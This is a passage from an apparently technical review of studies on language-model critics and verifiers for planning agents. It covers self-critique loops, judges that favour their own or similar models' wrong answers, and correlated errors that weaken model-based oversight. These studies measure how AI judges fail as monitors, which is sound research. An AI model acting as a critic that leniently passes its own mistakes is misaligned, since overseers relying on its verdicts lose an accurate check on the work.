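The wording of the question can matter as much as the number of votes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested three prompts for finding flaws in written reasoning. A general prompt detected 31% of the cases where a step was missing, and one that listed the types of error detected 79%. Both raised false alarms on 20% of the sound cases. A prompt aimed only at missing steps detected 90%, but raised false alarms on half of the sound cases. Accepting only the candidates that pass would multiply the odds that a candidate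 is sound, rather than missing a step, by about 1.2, 3.8 and 5 respectively. The last prompt therefore gives the highest precision, but would reject half of the sound candidates.

Finally, a critic may be able to call tools itself. Without them, it depends on whatever the planner happened to look up.

Suppose the user is bringing an elderly parent who walks slowly. A program has already checked the dates and the price, so the critic only has to judge whether the hotel is suitable:

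```
Request: {request}
Evidence: {hotel page, map data}
Proposed hotel: {hotel}

1. List what the request requires of the hotel, such as a lift.
2. For each requirement, quote the evidence that settles it.
   If there is none, write "unknown".
3. Do not use the planner's notes as evidence.

End with one word: PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
```

If the critic returns "unknown", the agent can look for the missing fact instead of discarding the hotel.

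### GPT-4 as its own critic

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate call to GPT-4 acted as critic, given the rules, the problem and the plan. If the critic rejected the plan, its comments went back to the planner. The loop ended when the critic accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. A second version replaced the critic with the plan validator VAL.

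| Method | Problems solved | Average number of plans written |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 1 |
| GPT-4 as critic | 55% | 3.48 |
| VAL as checker | 88% | 4.18 |

Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid and the critic accepted 54 of them. It also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of 84%.

The 84% figure overstates how often the critic accepts invalid plans, because it counts only final plans. The loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan, so most final plans are ones it accepted. At an average of 3.48 plans per problem, the critic also rejected about 248 earlier plans. If all of those were invalid, it accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The true rate lies between the two figures. For a user, the loop's precision matters most, and 38 of the 92 plans the critic approved were invalid.

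Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the test to four tasks with 100 problems each: Blocksworld, the version of Blocksworld with misleading names, the Game of 24 and graph colouring. The planner and the critic were both GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023. They measured the critic's errors on larger sets of proposed solutions, 4,100 for the Game of 24 and 500 for each of the other tasks, which avoids the problem of counting only final plans.

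| Task | Bad solutions accepted | Good solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring, the critic made the opposite kind of error from the 2023 Blocksworld test. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because it invented connections between points. The planner then had to replace correct answers, and its later answers were worse. In Blocksworld, the critic often misjudged whether an action's preconditions held.

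Some of the critic's verdicts did not follow from its own calculations. When Stechly and colleagues showed GPT-4 only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1% as correct.

The next table shows how many problems the planner solved with its own criticism and with a sound checker. In the last two columns, the planner received the original prompt every time, with no criticism or record of earlier attempts, and the program returned the first answer that passed the checker.

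| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Misleading names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-criticism lowered performance on three of the four tasks. The sound checker improved performance on all four, and most of that gain remained when the model received no criticism. On three tasks, 25 fresh attempts solved more problems than 15 rounds of detailed feedback. Fresh attempts also take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

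Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters much less than having a sound checker and enough guesses. One exception is Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, and fresh attempts achieved only about two-thirds of the full gain. Naming the error made a smaller difference in the 2023 test, where success on 50 problems was 86% with it and 74% without it. Specific criticism seems to help when the planner knows how to fix the error, such as a block that is in the way.

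### A critic that tracks the state

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, December 2025) reported a more positive result, using models from October 2024. The main model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was both planner and critic. The planner received 16 solved examples, and the loop allowed up to ten rounds of criticism.

The critic received the PDDL rules and had to go through the plan action by action:

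1. Find the action's preconditions in the rules.
2. Check whether each one holds in the current state.
3. Apply the action and write down the new state.

The language model could then conclude that the plan was correct, that it was wrong or that it missed the goal. VAL follows the same procedure, but a language model carries it out in text and can make mistakes at any step.

The faulty plan from the earlier example picks up B, stacks it on C and then picks up A. By the time the critic reaches the third action, it should have written that C is on A. Its own text then contains the reason to reject the plan, which a critic asked only for an overall opinion might never have noted.

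| Task | No critic | Critic | VAL in place of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Package delivery | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Package delivery, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Rooms with keys | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Rooms with keys, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

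With five votes on each plan, the result for 3–5 blocks rose to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% with VAL. On the same problems, the method also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

Bohnet and colleagues then tested the critic with parts of its prompt removed, on 1,000 other problems with 3–7 blocks. The planner's first plans solved 55% to 57% of these.

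| Critic | Problems solved | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| Eight worked examples, two votes | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| Eight worked examples, one vote | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| No worked examples | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Also without the PDDL rules | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without the instruction to check each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

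The last critic still had to reason before answering, but it added almost nothing. All these critics worked inside the same loop, so retrying alone can't explain the gain. The weakest critic accepted plans too early. Each round with one vote takes two calls, one to write a plan and one to judge it, so the call counts imply that the planner wrote about 3.1 plans per problem with the three-step critic and 1.7 with the weakest one.

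Two votes worked as well as five because a tie counted as a rejection, so a plan passed only if both calls accepted it. This is the same effect as in the voting example above, though the benefit is smaller than it would be if the calls' errors were independent.

The critic's main error was still accepting invalid plans, and it very rarely rejected valid ones. These false acceptances are why it still scored 13 points below VAL on problems with up to seven blocks.

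A critic's verdict can be correct even when its explanation is wrong. In one published example, a plan tries to pick up block b2 while b3 is on top of it. The critic rightly rejects the action, but it also lists "b2 is on the table" as false, although the plan put b2 on the table five actions earlier. A planner that acted on this explanation could try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

To see how much the results depended on the prompts, the researchers also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the templates that Stechly and colleagues had used for GPT-4. The planner got only one solved example.

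| Problem format and prompt | No critic | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary language, with written reasoning | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL, with written reasoning | 39.2% | 65.0% |

Using a newer model with the ordinary-language template produced a gain of less than one point, while exact rules and written reasoning together produced a gain of 26 points.

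### Critics inside an acting agent

In all these tests, the planner wrote a complete plan and could discard it without consequences. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also tested agents that act one step at a time. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten in each of five domains. Three were standard planning domains, including Blocksworld, and the other two involved assigning traffic to servers and hospital beds to patients. Each task had a PDDL model, hidden from the agents, that determined whether each action was possible. Ten tasks had no solution.

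The four models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which reasons at length before answering. An agent could use tools to read the task, list the possible actions or inspect the current state. A single impossible action ended the attempt. Each attempt was capped at 20 tool calls, or more for long tasks.

The critic was a separate call to the same model. It reviewed every proposed action before the agent carried it out. It read the same history as the agent but couldn't use the tools. A rejected proposal still counted towards the limit.

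| Model | Solvable tasks completed, no critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |

Without the critic, impossible actions ended 67% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 66% with it. The critic therefore either missed most of these actions or rejected them only for the agent to propose another impossible one. Its rejections used up calls, and 15.0% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% without a critic. The critic also increased token use by 80%.

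The critic didn't help agents recognise unsolvable tasks either. Agents without it recognised 5 of 40 cases, counting each task once per model, and agents with it recognised none.

Search did no better when the models wrote complete plans without acting. A version of Tree of Thoughts that kept the best two partial plans at each step used 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. GPT-4o's fell from 57.5% to 42.5%.

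The study is too small to rule out that a critic could be useful. Each set-up ran once on 40 solvable tasks. After correction for the number of comparisons, only a change in success rate of at least 22.5 percentage points would have counted as a clear effect, so smaller gains or losses could be chance. Still, no model did better with the critic, and timeouts rose because rejections used up calls.

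Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend putting a validator in front of the agent to block impossible actions, but they leave open whether agents would then recover. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives reason to doubt it. Models attempted sliding-tile puzzles with an outside program that supplied only legal moves, and none solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-mini made about 47 legal moves on average to get about six moves closer to the goal. GPT-5-Thinking made faster progress but often began to repeat itself. An agent needs a critic, a step scorer or the planner itself to distinguish useful legal steps from useless ones.

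### Why the results differ

Part of the dispute is about what to compare the critic with. In Blocksworld, even with GPT-4 as the critic, planning succeeded 55% of the time, against 40% for a single attempt. Bohnet and colleagues found much larger gains, but their critics rarely matched VAL. These results don't support replacing an existing sound checker with a critic. A critic is worth considering when no sound checker is available, and it should then be compared with having no evaluator.

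Much of the difference between the Blocksworld results comes from whether the critic had to write out the state. Valmeekam and colleagues let their critic answer in any format, while Bohnet and colleagues made theirs write out every precondition and every new state. When Bohnet and colleagues removed those instructions but kept the same model and problems, most of the gain disappeared.

The agents in the October 2026 study also had less information. A critic of a complete Blocksworld plan receives the starting state and all the rules. The acting agent's critic had only what the agent had already looked up, and agents in that set-up inspected the state before only 6.7% of their actions. The agents could have tracked the state from the task description, because every action had a predictable result. But if an agent lost track of the state, a critic reading the same history could easily make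 the same mistake.

Errors also had worse consequences in that study, because a wrong rejection used up part of the acting agent's limited budget and one missed error ended the attempt. When Bohnet's critic wrongly rejected a plan, the planner could write another.

Only the effect of the written state has been tested directly. No one varied the information and the consequences of errors separately, so their roles are plausible but unproven. A useful experiment would give the acting agent's critic the true state before every action and change nothing else.

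### Judging predicted outcomes

When an action can't be tried first, a critic has to judge a prediction of its result. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, November 2026) tested how much the quality of that prediction matters. GPT-4o proposed three plans for a small robot arm, such as moving a red block to the left of a blue one. A world model, a network trained to predict what a scene will look like after an action, predicted the result of each plan. A critic then estimated whether the goal held in the predicted scene. This critic was a trained network rather than a call to a language model, but a language model judging predicted results would depend on them in the same way.

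The robot had to carry out a plan even if the critic hadn't approved one after two rounds of replanning. With the new world model, the critic approved every plan that the robot carried out. A critic trained on an older world model's predictions, and used with that model, approved only 62%. Its approval was a poor guide to success, since approved plans succeeded 59% of the time and unapproved ones 67%.

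A separate test on 42 real scenes excluded errors caused by the arm dropping or misplacing blocks. After a program had matched the camera image to the training images, the system ranked a correct plan first in 97.6% of scenes with the new world model and 71.4% with the older one. On raw camera images, the figures were 71.4% and 23.8%. Guessing would have scored about 6%.

Overall, the robot completed 83.3% of 60 attempts with the new world model, 61.7% with the older one and 53.3% with GPT-4o alone. Better plans can explain only a small part of the 30-point gain over GPT-4o alone, because GPT-4o already proposed a correct plan 93.3% of the time and correcting the rest could add at most about 7 points. The other failures came from the arm, so the ranking test is better evidence for the critic.

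GPT-4o alone succeeded only 17% of the time on a simulated assembly task, which left more room for improvement. Success rose to 58% with the new world model and 43% with the older one. Plans that the critic accepted succeeded more often with the older model (76.2%, compared with 61.8% for the new one), but its critic also rejected more plans (69.8%, compared with 49.0%) and used up the replanning budget on harder attempts. A critic with higher precision can therefore still lead to fewer completed tasks.

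For a web agent, a real page or a trial run may serve the same purpose as a better world model. If a sandbox is available, a critic asked whether a booking form will accept two guests should see the form's response there rather than the planner's description of what should happen.

### Critics that reason before answering

Most of the critics above were models that do not reason at length before answering. Models that do are more reliable at checking work, although the available tests differ from the self-criticism loops.

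*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) had models write, check and revise logic programs for 1,000 problems. Of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, 5.1% were wrong, compared with 12.4% for o4-mini, 13.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 37.3% for DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length. These are shares of approved answers, so they also depend on how often each model wrote a correct program.

Reasoning models can still be too lenient. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), critics looked for wrong actions in plans for household tasks. Almost all the actions that DeepSeek-R1 flagged were real errors, but it found only 62% to 68% of the errors in the plans. Gemini 2.5 found 84% to 89%, with few false alarms.

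A reasoning model can also translate the plan into a form that a program can check. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used models to translate plans written in ordinary language into input for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can break a stated rule. With GPT-5 as translator, 96% of the verdicts were correct, compared with about 52% with GPT-4o. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching the plan, so the checker's verdict may not apply to the original plan.

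*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) examines whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. It proves that this is possible in domains where every effect of an action changes the state, a condition that many classical planning tasks meet. It also shows that transformers should not be expected to learn this in some domains that don't meet the condition. A critic's accuracy on short plans is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on long ones.

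Tests in September 2026 on realistic agent work had more mixed results. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used six models as customer-service agents for a shop. Each model also acted as the critic of its own finished work, seeing at most the last eight messages and without access to the shop's database. The critic rejected 83 of 137 failed attempts (61%) and 16 of 92 successful ones (17%). Accepting only the attempts the critic passed would raise the share of correct results in this sample from 40% to 58%, for less than one cent per attempt.

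That is useful as a final check, but 54 of the 130 accepted results were still wrong. The check also came too late to prevent harm, because the agent might already have issued a refund or cancelled an order during a rejected attempt.

Finding the exact step where a long attempt went wrong is harder still. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the first mistake in agents' runs. People had marked these mistakes, counting a step as wrong only if the agent could have known better at the time. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either flagged too many correct runs or missed too many failures.

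Larger models did not solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the labelled mistakes, and it located mistakes better than any of the six. When it chose among several attempts at computer tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. For long runs, training an evaluator on labelled examples of real mistakes may therefore help more than using a larger model with a better prompt.

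## When the critic and the planner share a model family

Developers often use the model that wrote a plan to critique it, because the agent already has access to that model. A same-family critic is either the planner itself or another model from the same developer's series. Such a critic can work, as it did when Bohnet and colleagues had a model check its own Blocksworld plans action by action. But a same-family critic often accepts wrong answers that an unrelated critic would reject.

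Suppose the trip planner takes "Thursday" to mean 11 December instead of 10 December, and a critic from the same model family approves the plan. Three explanations are possible, and a different test would reveal each.

| Explanation | Why the critic passes the wrong date | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency | It passes almost every plan | It also passes wrong plans by unrelated models |
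| Preference for familiar text | The plan reads like its own writing | It rejects the same plan in another model's wording |
| Shared gap in knowledge or reasoning | It would have chosen 11 December too | It makes the same mistake without seeing the plan |

When a critic approves bad plans from a planner in its own model family, the remedy depends on the cause. If the critic is too lenient, a stricter prompt or threshold may help. If it scores plans too highly because their wording resembles its own, rewriting them in a neutral format may remove that wording. Neither change helps when both models make the same factual error, such as getting Thursday's date wrong. The developer then needs to give the critic a calendar or use a different critic.

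### Self-checking in 37 models

Lu and colleagues, who introduced the verifier gain, tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics and factual questions. Each critic received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, then gave a verdict. The answers came from the critic itself, from other models in its family or from other families.

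Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the critic came from another family. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. In a separate test on 12 models, critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, even when the two models came from different families.

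Training models to reason made this pattern stronger. It raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. When the trained models checked their own answers, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. They did improve at checking answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a mistake remains after the model's own checks, the model will probably miss it again. However, counting phrases is a rough measure of self-checking, and part of the result has a simpler explanation. A model that solves 90% of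 problems can gain at most 10 percentage points by checking itself, but there is much more room for improvement when it critiques weaker planners.

The comparison between families also has weaknesses. The DeepSeek models in the study were built on Qwen models, and the researchers counted the basic and fully trained versions of a model as separate families. Some cross-family pairs were therefore related, so the study may understate the advantage of an unrelated critic. It may also overstate that advantage, because each critic judged different wrong answers in each setting. A strong model may accept its own mistakes because they are subtle, not because they are its own.

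All nine tasks had single answers that the critic judged once. None involved an agent's plan, a tool call or a state that changes between steps. The differences between tasks may still carry over to planning. Gains were larger in mathematics, logic and Sudoku, where checking can be easier than solving, and smaller for factual questions, where checking requires the same knowledge as answering. In travel planning, adding up the price of a trip resembles the mathematics tasks, while knowing how long it takes to get from Lisbon airport to a hotel resembles the factual questions.

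### Every model judges the same mistakes

Researchers can separate how lenient a critic is from how it treats its own errors only if every critic judges the same wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models this way on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation that didn't reveal which model had written them. Their statistical model then adjusted for some critics accepting more answers than others and some models' mistakes being easier to accept.

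All six critics were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by the other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. The critics were also lenient in general. When they judged only their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. If the odds ratio were 3, a critic that accepts 71% of its own errors would accept about 45% of comparable errors by other models, so general leniency would account for more than half of the acceptances.

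The effect on a search can be large. Take the earlier planner that succeeds 30% of the time, with a critic that accepts 90% of good plans and 20% of unrelated planners' bad ones. A false acceptance rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 3 raises these to 0.75, which is a rate of about 43%. The precision formula then gives these results:

| Odds ratio for the planner's own errors | False acceptance rate | Precision | Verifier gain |
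|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 20% | 66% | 36 points |
| 2.32 | 37% | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 43% | 47% | 17 points |
| 8.53 | 68% | 36% | 6 points |

The odds ratios come from small models reading medical images, so the table shows how sensitive precision is to this effect and doesn't predict what a planning agent would do.

Jin and colleagues also tested for a shared gap by having a model retry questions it had answered wrongly, with its first answer hidden. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. Hiding the plan from a critic therefore keeps the plan from influencing the critic's answer, but usually doesn't make that answer better.

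A third test replaced each image with a similar one from a different case. The critics still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. Most of their approvals evidently didn't depend on image details that could have exposed a mistake.

The errors also persisted when the planner received the critic's comments. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the critic's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

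### Hard questions or self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They reproduced four earlier studies in which models seemed to favour their own answers. The cases that matter are those in which a critic compares its own inferior answer with a better one from another model. In these cases, they replaced the critic's answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question and measured whether the critic's votes changed.

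On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when the critic had no answer of its own in the comparison. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Larger models tended to show more real self-preference, as Lu and colleagues also found.

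The control shows that critics judge poorly on questions they can't answer, whoever wrote the answer, so most of the 89.6% is not evidence of favouritism. It could still come from a gap in ability that the planner and critic share, which makes the result less reassuring for agents. When a planner criticises its own mistakes, it is always judging a task it has already failed, whereas an unrelated critic may be able to solve some of those tasks.

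### Familiar wording and authorship labels

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics favour text that sounds like their own. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) chose between pairs of answers from the same families, but never saw their own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge from that family than from the other three.

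Comparing several judges on the same family's answers was essential to separate bias from answer quality. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for other families showed a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

On average, the judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. When the researchers controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. However, predictability reflects shared mistakes as well as style. A model that wrongly treats Thursday as 11 December will also assign that date a higher probability in another model's plan, so a shared mistake can look like a preference for familiar text. Answer order was a bigger problem than familiar style or shared mistakes, since swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

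Another experiment rules out familiarity as the only cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) kept the work under review the same and changed only the label naming its author. In one set of ratings, labelling the work as the judge's own raised its score by almost 0.6 points, while who had actually written it changed the score by less than 0.1. The simplest precaution is to leave the planner's name out of the critic's prompt, but Jin and colleagues had already done that, and their critics still accepted more of their own errors.

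Objective criteria don't remove self-preference bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge, without running code, whether outputs met requirements that code could check, such as "no commas" or passing a unit test. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio can come from two low error rates. Its own failures may also be harder to notice. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. More reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias.

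Newer judges show the same tendency, but its size depends on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a GPT judge called Terra graded all models' answers strictly. It gave its own medical answers lower scores than other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. For a planning agent, the critic's false acceptance rate on the planner's mistakes is more informative than either figure.

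### Mistakes shared across developers

Choosing a critic from another developer helps only if the critic makes different mistakes from the planner. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
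| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on shared errors, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public sign of a connection between them.

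Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The basic form of the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

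where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected by chance. If these two models match on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B).

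Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for the planners of late 2026. If it does, finding an independent critic becomes harder as planners improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this correlation would appear even without shared gaps, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

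### When two critics make the same mistake

In the earlier voting example, two calls to a critic that accepts 20% of bad plans both accepted only 4% of them, because the example assumed independent errors. If two critics each have a false acceptance rate of $f$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of bad plans that both accept is

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

If two critics each accept 20% of bad plans and their errors are independent, both accept the same bad plan 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so three times as many bad plans pass both critics. The second critic then accepts 60% of the bad plans that the first accepted, instead of 20%.

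For the planner that succeeds 30% of the time, one critic gives a precision of 66%. Requiring approval from two independent critics raises it to 90%. If the two critics' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among good plans and among bad plans, precision rises only to 75%.

Adding more critics helps less and less. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026), in a study of panels of models, uses a model in which each task has its own difficulty, which makes errors correlate. Applied to critics, it gives the chance that all $M$ of them accept a bad plan:

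$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{fk+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

| Critics that must all accept | Bad plans accepted, independent errors | Bad plans accepted, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% |

Five correlated critics let through more bad plans than two independent ones.

### Choosing another family or a panel

Liu measured how strongly errors were correlated when models solved the same problems. The correlations averaged 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different developers. If critics' verdicts were correlated to the same degree, two critics that each accept 20% of bad plans would both accept 14.9% of bad plans when they are the same model, 12.3% when they are different models from one family, and 11.5% when they come from different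 developers. Most of the improvement comes from using a different model, even one from the same family. Changing the family adds little, and on three of the five test sets, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of models from different developers.

In Liu's main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Each member of the panel (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem without seeing those solutions, so the panel didn't criticise them. The program returned the solution whose answer matched the answers of the most panel members.

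| Task | Qwen scores its own solutions | Majority vote of the 12 | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (198) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

Qwen's scores for its own solutions did no better than a simple vote, and usually did worse. The panel did best on all four, but it included other capable models, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence. Liu tested that separately by comparing mixed panels with repeated attempts by single models of the same average accuracy. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points ahead on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points, so the clear evidence that independence itself helps comes mainly from the 30 mathematics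 problems in AIME 2024.

When all four models in the panel agreed on a MATH-500 problem, they were right 99.5% of the time, but their unanimous answers on GPQA were right only 76.9% of the time. In one chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Voting can't detect this kind of error because all the models give the same wrong answer.

Panels of critics have similar limits. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The judges' quality contributed more to the improvement than the variety of families.

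Voting on whole plans is also difficult because two valid plans can look completely different. For code, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on the same inputs. Programs passed held-out tests 95.2% of the time when the panel was unanimous, compared with 52.9% when it split. A trip-planning agent could similarly have each model work out the check-in date or the total price, then compare those answers instead of the whole trips.

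A second model can check the planner's answer with less compute if it doesn't generate any text. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run the second model once over the answer and measure how improbable each token is under that model. On MMLU, this measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The method needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and the researchers tested it on small models and short answers.

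### Tying the verdict to new evidence

A panel still relies on what its members already know. Another approach is to make the verdict depend on a fact that the planner didn't have or didn't look at. Jin and colleagues built such a check, MirageCheck, using the same model throughout:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer.
2. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the detail that would decide between them.
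3. A fresh call sees only the image and this question, and records what the image shows.
4. A last call sees the record and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the record supports.

The original answer keeps its approval only if the record supports it. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that simply had the model answer again. An earlier, simpler version withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that had passed, but also from 12.1% of the right ones, which implies that the share of approved answers that were right rose only from about 43% to 46%. The model still had to read the image correctly, and if both of its answers contained the same error, there was no difference to investigate.

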